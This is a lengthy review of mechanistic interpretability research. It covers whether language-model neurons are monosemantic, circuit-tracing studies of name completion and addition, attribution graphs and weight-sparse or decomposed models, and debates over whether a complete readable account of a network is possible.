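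Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the smaller versions' neurons should have combined unrelated things instead. This is good evidence against superposition in the neurons of that network, although it relies on his judgement of which neurons are interpretable, and language may make different demands on a network than image recognition does.

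Cammarata reports preliminary results from Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. About 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic researchers scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

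Much of this difference could come from better tools and different criteria. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded first to "iy", then to "diy" as training went on, and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but Cammarata counts these responses as related and calls the process recursive generalisation. A neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on stories about other voyages, and some of its seemingly unrelated activations come just before the word "boat". A tool that used only the preceding text had missed this pattern.

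Each of these explanations is convincing, but the more such links a judge accepts, the fewer neurons will count as polysemantic. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. He thinks a single score matters less than why things share a neuron. But someone trying to read the model still needs to know whether an active neuron means "diy" or "iy", even if the two have a common history.

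### Tests on a newer model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study that Cammarata co-authored, followed the essay in November. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of each token's neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect on the rest of the model came from its strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description of what makes a neuron strongly active therefore covers the cases where it has most of its effect.

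Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by their causes and effects in the rest of the network. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

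- **Detection.** A language model used the description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real activations. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be restored.
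- **Writing new text.** Agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest of these tests to pass. The description "ships" would separate passages about the *Titanic* from random text very well, although it doesn't explain why the neuron ignores ferries. The simulation test is better evidence because it requires the right values at the right tokens and measures what happens to the model's predictions, but it covers only strong activations. Testing a description on newly written text rules out one that only happens to fit the passages the researchers collected.

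Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, so explanations that use neurons don't have to be longer than those that use autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream instead of only at what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

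One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a question about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the output "John" more likely. This connection is hard to see from the inputs, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. So some neurons may have looked polysemantic because researchers labelled them by their inputs rather than by the output those inputs shared.

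In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and effects, then used them to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This matches what Google DeepMind found for sparse autoencoders. At steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods, and they need no second network or labelled data.

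### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues took their figure of 92.2% from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep each model within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The table shows the results for the dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

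| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, for example, it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. The smaller share helps us find which small part of a model is at work on a given token. But following everything that contributes to a prediction is harder in a larger model, even if every neuron has a perfect label, because there is much more to follow.

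inneratom-ai also found that the figure of 92.2% leaves out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If we include its neurons, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

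The router may make neurons look more selective too. If it sends mostly medical texts to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to respond only to medicine. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method and found that the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the selectivity comes from sorting tokens into groups. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It also hasn't yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

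### Where superposition may remain

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects some form of superposition in the residual stream, partly because the stream has much less room. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million MLP neurons in total, all writing to a stream only a few thousand numbers wide. Linsefors also thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. In addition, when researchers at Goodfire used a method that splits a model's weights into separate components, they found fewer working components in the MLP layers than neurons.

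This view would explain why both sides have evidence. The MLP neurons could be mostly readable, while the stream that connects them still packs many features into few dimensions. But it is not settled. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons as polysemantic and superposition as a way for models to make the most of their capacity.

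### From labels to computations

Cammarata's essay drew strong praise and some sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata said some readers had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

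These replies came before the measurements by Tigges and colleagues, which partly address the complaint that the essay was only a hunch. The measurements don't address Hilton's objection, which would apply even if every neuron had a good label. For example, ARC could describe several neurons in its small network for finding the second-largest number, but couldn't explain the network's accuracy. A label describes when a neuron is active or what it adds. To understand the computation, we also have to know how the neurons combine to produce one answer rather than another.

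Labels don't make the connections between parts readable either. Suppose we know what the three directions for chess, cooking and tax mean. If one layer writes chess to the stream and a later layer reads cooking from it, the connection between the two has a strength of −0.5. This connection appears only because three directions have to share a plane, and it has no effect if the two subjects never occur together, but we might misread it as a rule that texts about chess are not about cooking. Turner and colleagues call connections like this interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model. In the larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found that many connections linked features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anyone trying to read the weights as a program would have to work out which connections to ignore.

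The effect of a feature can also depend on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that made a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. He also found two directions that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated third. These results show that we can't assume a direction means the same thing at every strength. This matters for experiments like the one in which researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. However, Hewitt had to search for his directions, so they don't show that a model's own features usually behave this way.

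Labels match a model's computation more closely when it recalls facts. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so they couldn't point to a single neuron for each fact. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact. A reader could therefore use the labels to get a rough idea of how the model recalls the fact, but not to predict what changing any one neuron would do.

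We should also learn something from a label that we couldn't learn from the text itself. If a prompt mentions the *Titanic*, we gain little from learning that the *Titanic* neuron is active. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It suggests using unusual inputs such as nonsense, attempts to get around safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. People who read models for safety reasons care most about unfamiliar situations like these, where labels based on ordinary text could easily fail.

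## Tracing how a language model carries out a task

To find out how the parts of a model work together, researchers change one part while the model is running and look at what happens to its answer. They mostly use ablation, which removes a part's output, and patching, which replaces it with output from another run. Consider this pair of sentences:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
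- When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

The first sentence should continue with "Mary" and the second with "John". To patch an attention head, we run the model on the second sentence and save the head's output at the last word. Then we run the model on the first sentence, replacing the head's output at the last word with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Mary" to "John", the head must carry information that depends on who gives the drink, because the sentences are otherwise identical.

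Ablating the head by setting its output to zero can do damage unrelated to the names. Suppose one number in the output always lies between 4 and 6, and only its variation within that range depends on the names. Later layers may rely on the number being around 5, so a zero would disrupt them even if they made no use of the names. Replacing the number with its average, 5, removes only the variation.

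We also have to choose which sentences to average over. In each sentence of our pair, one name appears twice. An average over many such sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which the model might use to answer. Averaging over sentences with three different names removes that information too.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the first one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences.

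The researchers started from the answer and worked backwards. They patched each head's output only along its direct route to a particular later part of the model, so that effects passing through other heads didn't count. This led them to a circuit with three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. At the last word, other heads read this record and steer later heads away from both places where "John" appears.
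3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. One group makes the model less likely to give the right answer, and the researchers think this may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

To measure how faithful the circuit is, the researchers ablated all the heads outside it. In the full model, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong name on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The circuit alone kept 87% of this gap. But they left every MLP layer running, and GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The circuit therefore explains how information about the names moves, but not what the MLP layers contribute.

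A faithful circuit can still leave out heads that the model uses. When the researchers ablated all the name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads compensated. To check for more omissions, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results were close when the heads were chosen at random or came from a single group. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, the difference between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap. A simpler circuit without the backup heads and the opposing heads was at least as faithful as the full circuit, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

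In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that small changes in how researchers do the ablation can also change a circuit's score a lot. For example, researchers can replace activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and they can ablate whole heads or single connections. The 87% figure therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

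Better evidence for the circuit comes from testing a prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary between the two mentions of John, so that both names appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. Someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, as the researchers point out, but the circuit explains why it exists. Researchers still use the task to test new methods, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) did with sparse features.

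### Addition as a bag of rules

One team found the indirect-object circuit in a single small model. Several teams have studied how larger models add numbers, so we can compare their accounts.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly used Llama 3 8B, which encodes every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. By patching in activations from unrelated problems, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last token, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 96%, and faithfulness stayed high with only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers.

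Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular remainder. None of them has to identify the answer alone. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers that end in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule for answers near 160 could put 158 slightly ahead of 168. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule.

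They tested the account by removing all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. We would expect a partial drop like this if several rules contribute to each answer. When the model made mistakes, the relevant neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer, though there were enough of them.

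### Addition around a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They think the models add these numbers using a version of the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues proposed to explain how small networks add modulo 113.

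The sum 36 + 59 shows how this would work. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° (six steps) and 59 is at 324° (nine steps). The angles add up to 540°, the same direction as 180° (five steps), so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the researchers found that MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and that later layers turn it into an answer. In some layers, this helix, described by only nine parameters, fitted the last token's activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. The researchers found the same helix for the sum in two other models. These results are good evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that they calculate it by adding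 angles, because a different calculation could produce the same helix.

### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and described the results in two companion papers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model works on the answer's rough size and last digit along parallel paths. The table shows the main features on each path.

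| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | About 36 and about 60 | Ends in 6 and ends in 9 |
| Combine them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 + 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path doesn't need to be very accurate, because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are much further away.

The middle step is necessary because of how features work. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain that a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of digits with a sum of 5, and f(a, b) is its total for the digits a and b. Each digit contributes a fixed amount, so

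f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature will therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have the wrong sum. The model avoids this problem by first using separate features for particular pairs of digits, like a table of one-digit sums.

Ameisen and colleagues then reversed the values of the features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the rough path intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92 (from 6 + 6). So the interventions are better evidence for the two paths than for an exact account of how the model calculates the last digit.

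The model also uses its 6 + 9 feature outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. A stored list of arithmetic problems wouldn't explain this, because the citation doesn't contain an addition problem.

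When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But they traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same two paths. Models learn to explain addition from explanations people have written, separately from learning to add.

### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

The three accounts describe different levels of the calculation, and partly different models.

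| Account | Models | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Rules followed by single neurons |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J and two other open models | The arrangement of numbers in the activations |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model | Learned features and the connections between them |

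Much of what these studies found is compatible. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 implements one of the rules Nikankin and colleagues described, and it also corresponds to one position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules and also described the connections between them, so they call the mechanism a "graph of heuristics" instead of a bag. They see the work on helices as complementary to their own, although a few of their features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit on any circle.

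The accounts disagree about whether the models use a single method. The clock algorithm treats all pairs of numbers alike, while a collection of rules can have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons failed to respond to problems that fit their rule, and they regard circles as only part of the mechanism. These gaps favour the collection of rules, but an imprecise clock would make mistakes too. Both teams studied GPT-J, but their work doesn't settle the question.

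All three accounts mainly concern short sums that a model answers immediately. They don't cover models that write out their working before answering, which can break a long sum into steps. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might use a different method, perhaps one closer to what children learn.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers found the two paths for 36 + 59 with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence each other and the model's answer on one prompt. Nikankin and colleagues could guess what to look for because arithmetic problems have a simple structure. Attribution graphs are meant for prompts where researchers have no good guess about what to look for.

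The method begins with a replacement model, in which learned features take the place of the MLP neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, and each one reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The replacement model is a poor substitute for the original because errors build up from layer to layer. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, even the best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

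The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. At every layer they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the output rebuilt from features. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and keep them fixed. The corrected version gives the same answer as the original, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Nobody can read the error terms, so a graph in which they have a large influence explains little. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting the model separately for each prompt partly defeats the purpose of finding the mechanism the original model really uses.

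Fixing the attention patterns makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

influence = activation of the first feature × strength of the connection.

If "ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to the "6 + 9" feature, it adds 1 to that feature's total. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. The usual settings remove about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduce the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then label what is left and group similar features by hand.

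A graph can show more than one route to an answer. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found both a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to work out the answer and use a memorised association at the same time. An experiment that only swaps Texas for California would confirm the first route without revealing the second.

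The corrected replacement model might still work differently from the original, so the researchers test their graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. The graphs therefore seem more reliable as rough outlines than as detailed accounts of each step.

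The largest gap in attribution graphs is that they don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came up earlier, but not why an attention head attended to that earlier word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph can show the model copying the letter B without showing how it determined that B was correct. The indirect-object circuit is mostly about why heads attend to one name and not another, so an attribution graph would leave out most of what Wang and colleagues found.

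### Tracing a known mechanism again

We can check a tracing method by using it on a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. One such mechanism is how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied in 2023. They found neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely.

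For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model and made an attribution graph for this sentence. The most influential features did favour larger numbers, and the researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But many of the features were hard to explain as parts of a comparison between two years. One favoured years above 60 almost regardless of when the war began, so it would support 1762 as the end of a war that started in 1790. Another affected the answer only if the starting year was 1711. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

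The researchers also found a feature that favours even years after odd ones. In ordinary text it is active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". It may represent opposites in general, but it has no obvious use in this task.

Goodfire chose the features using only one sentence, and using many sentences might have given a cleaner result. The replication shows that attribution graphs can reveal relevant parts of a known mechanism, but someone who didn't already know the mechanism would have had trouble working it out from these features.

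Part of the difficulty may come from the transcoder, which can divide up a calculation differently from the original model. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem, and the replacement model's errors, by tracing circuits through the original model's own neurons. Researchers still have to explain the attention patterns.

### How much of a model's behaviour these studies cover

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say their account captures only a small fraction of what the model does. They chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, so we can't use the figure to estimate what share of ordinary conversations researchers could explain.

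The faithfulness scores are much higher but apply to far fewer inputs. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit was measured on sentences made from 15 templates, and the 96% for arithmetic was measured on short problems that the model already answers correctly. We can't add these figures to estimate how much of a model researchers understand, because nobody has a list of all the tasks a model performs. Jacob Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01% for the best models is only a judgement, but nothing in these studies contradicts it.

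Speed is another limit. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often see the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture after an hour or two, though testing that picture can take longer. At one or two hours per prompt, people could examine only a tiny fraction of what a widely used chatbot writes, so broad coverage would require automation or mechanisms that explain many prompts.

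### Training models to have smaller circuits

The methods described so far analyze models that have already been trained. OpenAI researchers instead tried to train models that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers trained the models on computer code and then removed every part that a particular task didn't need.

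One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a Python program with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. An early neuron becomes active at any quotation mark, and a second neuron indicates which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This account uses the model's own neurons and weights, with no replacement model or error terms.

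Across a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than even the smaller Apertus model has.

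We also learn little from a readable sparse model about the models people already use, which may do the same tasks differently. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with connections that translate between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

### Splitting up the weights

Researchers at Goodfire have tried to get simple parts out of an ordinary model by splitting its weights instead of its activations. A sparse autoencoder can show that "Texas" is present in the activations, but not which weights put it there. Goodfire's method writes each matrix of weights as a sum of simple components:

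W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component detects one direction, v, in its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. In an idealised case, one component might detect "Michael Jordan" and write "basketball", while another detects "Dallas" and writes "Texas".

A matrix like this can be split in countless ways, most of which would be meaningless. The method looks for a split in which the model needs as few components as possible for each input, and removing any combination of the others leaves its output almost unchanged. On a question about Dallas, for example, removing the basketball component should make no difference. The method therefore uses ablation to help find the components, whereas the other methods mostly use it to check an explanation afterwards.

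A component can involve many neurons, and a single neuron can take part in several components, so the method doesn't rely on neurons being the right units. Goodfire used it in 2026 to find that MLP layers have fewer working components than neurons. An MLP layer has one matrix that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it, so to explain even a single layer, researchers also have to work out which components of the two matrices belong together.

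## Arguments about whether a complete readable account is possible

No method has yet produced a complete readable account of a large language model. Some researchers expect better methods to produce one, while others suspect that no account short enough to read exists. Guest and colleagues reject the question because they think experts already understand these models.

### Whether building a network means understanding it

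Mysterians are philosophers who think that people can never understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues object to similar claims about machines, calling them inappropriate at best and malicious at worst, because an air of mystery helps companies sell AI. In their view, experts know a network's structure, its purpose and the mathematical function it should approximate, and the only thing experts don't understand is the data stored inside it.

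Part of their argument is that an artificial neuron does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard, well-understood statistical method that weighs several factors to estimate a probability. They see no reason why thousands of such units together should be any harder to understand. They also argue that we can understand networks that sometimes surprise us, just as physicists understand the double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) even though nobody can predict for long how it will swing.

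The usual reply is that experts know a network's goal and its arithmetic, but not the algorithm that connects them. Knowing what one unit does doesn't reveal the algorithm, because a group of units can do things no single unit can. For example, a single unit can't detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, for the same reason that a single feature couldn't pick out the pairs of digits with a given sum. Two layers of units can, and what they compute depends on the connections training gives them. Similarly, people knew how a single particle moves long before they could explain the temperature and pressure of a gas.

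In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares training a model to gardening. A gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and pull up the weeds without learning how the plant works.

We can test the claim about data on networks trained on data we fully understand. The network that adds modulo 113 learned from a table of sums that anyone could write out. Yet Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find its method, and researchers still disagree about some of the steps. So the data can't be the only thing we don't understand.

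Compressing data also takes an algorithm, and the data doesn't determine which one. A chess program could reduce millions of games to a rule that adds up each side's pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This rule is very lossy because it treats any two boards with the same pieces alike, wherever the pieces are. Another program could reduce the same games to a different rule. Similarly, a database of chess positions could search two moves ahead whenever users ask about a position it doesn't contain. They couldn't tell from an answer alone whether it came from a record or from the search. Calling a network a database therefore doesn't specify its algorithm.

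Some of this dispute is about the word "understand". If it means knowing how a machine is built and what it is for, Guest and colleagues are right. They are also right that a gap in our knowledge of the algorithm is no evidence that a network has a mind. But knowing the algorithm has practical uses. Wang and colleagues used their account of how GPT-2 small finds the right name to predict which extra sentence would make it fail. They would not have found that sentence by knowing only the model's purpose and arithmetic.

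### What networks can compute and what training finds

Guest and colleagues also write that neural networks "can only but provide correlations". Two kinds of proof seem to contradict this claim. The first shows that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as we like over a limited range of inputs. The second shows that a transformer that writes out intermediate results and reads them back in can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory.

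Both proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. A large enough lookup table can also match any function on a finite list of inputs, but we wouldn't conclude that the table calculates anything. A network of fixed size that has to answer immediately is also much more limited than the proofs suggest. Othello-GPT, for example, has too few layers to update its board after every move. Nobody knows whether training can find most of the algorithms that a network could run in principle, or only a small set of simple ones.

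Trained networks are better evidence. Some small transformers learned the two-round method for copying a list, and the modular-addition network learned a calculation that works for sums it never saw in training. Neither is well described as just a correlation. The loose collection of rules that Llama 3 8B seems to use for arithmetic is closer to what Guest and colleagues have in mind. The proofs rule out a general argument that networks can't run algorithms, but we have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it runs one.

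### A network with no short description

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) think that researchers understand a network's training code, which can be shorter than 100 lines, but not the trained network. They suggest that a real understanding would let programmers write the finished network without training it. They doubt that this is possible for complicated tasks, because a description of the network might be too long for anyone to communicate.

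Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a list like this for Go. A few rules help, but however many a player has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information. Authors have tried for centuries to reduce Go to instructional books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this partly to the number of possible games, which they put at around 10¹⁶⁰⁰ even counting only reasonably likely ones.

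The number of possible games is a poor guide to the length of the best description. A child can learn one rule for adding any two five-digit numbers, and it covers billions of sums. Even perfect play in Go has a short description: search every possible continuation and choose a move that leads to the best guaranteed result. A program that did this would take far too long to run. Go seems to lack a description that is both short and fast enough to use, though nobody has proved that none exists.

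Lillicrap and Kording's argument about knowledge of the world is more convincing. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a description has to list them. They cite an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 categories of objects, and they think people know at least a few bytes, and possibly megabytes, about each.

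We can estimate the length of such a description for a model with 8 billion weights. In tests with random strings, small models stored at most 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the larger model could hold 3.6 gigabytes of incompressible content, which would fill about 7,000 books of 500 kilobytes each and take about 20 years to read at a book a day. That count assumes the densest possible code. Ordinary English prose carries only about 0.85 bits per character, so a plain English version would take nearly 70,000 books.

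| What the books would contain | Size | Number of books |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits each | 16 GB | 32,000 |
| All the weights at 4 bits each | 4 GB | 8,000 |
| Incompressible content at 3.6 bits per weight | 3.6 GB | 7,200 |
| Facts at 1 bit per weight | 1 GB | 2,000 |
| What a person knows about their own language | 1.5 MB | 3 |
| A compressed network for recognising images | 0.4 MB | 1 |

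The calculation assumes that the weights are full of content that can't be described more briefly, and there is little evidence for this. Engineers routinely round the weights of finished models from 16 bits to four, usually with only a small loss of quality, though rounding to two bits tends to do much more damage. The four-bit version completely describes a program that behaves almost like the original, so a description needs at most about 4 gigabytes. It could be far shorter, because a model trained on text, unlike one trained on random strings, may use much of its capacity for rules that somebody could state more briefly. We should therefore treat 7,000 books as close to the maximum length, not as the most likely one.

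The last row of the table shows that even a short description can be unreadable. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers could not easily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, these numbers would fit in one book, but reading it would not teach anyone how the network recognises a cat. ARC's network with 432 weights would fit on a page or two, but ARC only partly understands it.

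### Facts used by a short program

Most of a complete account might be a list of facts. In a 2023 debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq accepted that part of GPT-3 stores data, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother. He compared this part to a hard disk, whose contents we don't need to memorise to understand a computer. He argued that we would understand GPT-3 if we knew how the rest of it selects and uses those facts. He pointed out that programmers in 2005 could already store facts in a database but couldn't write a program that talked.

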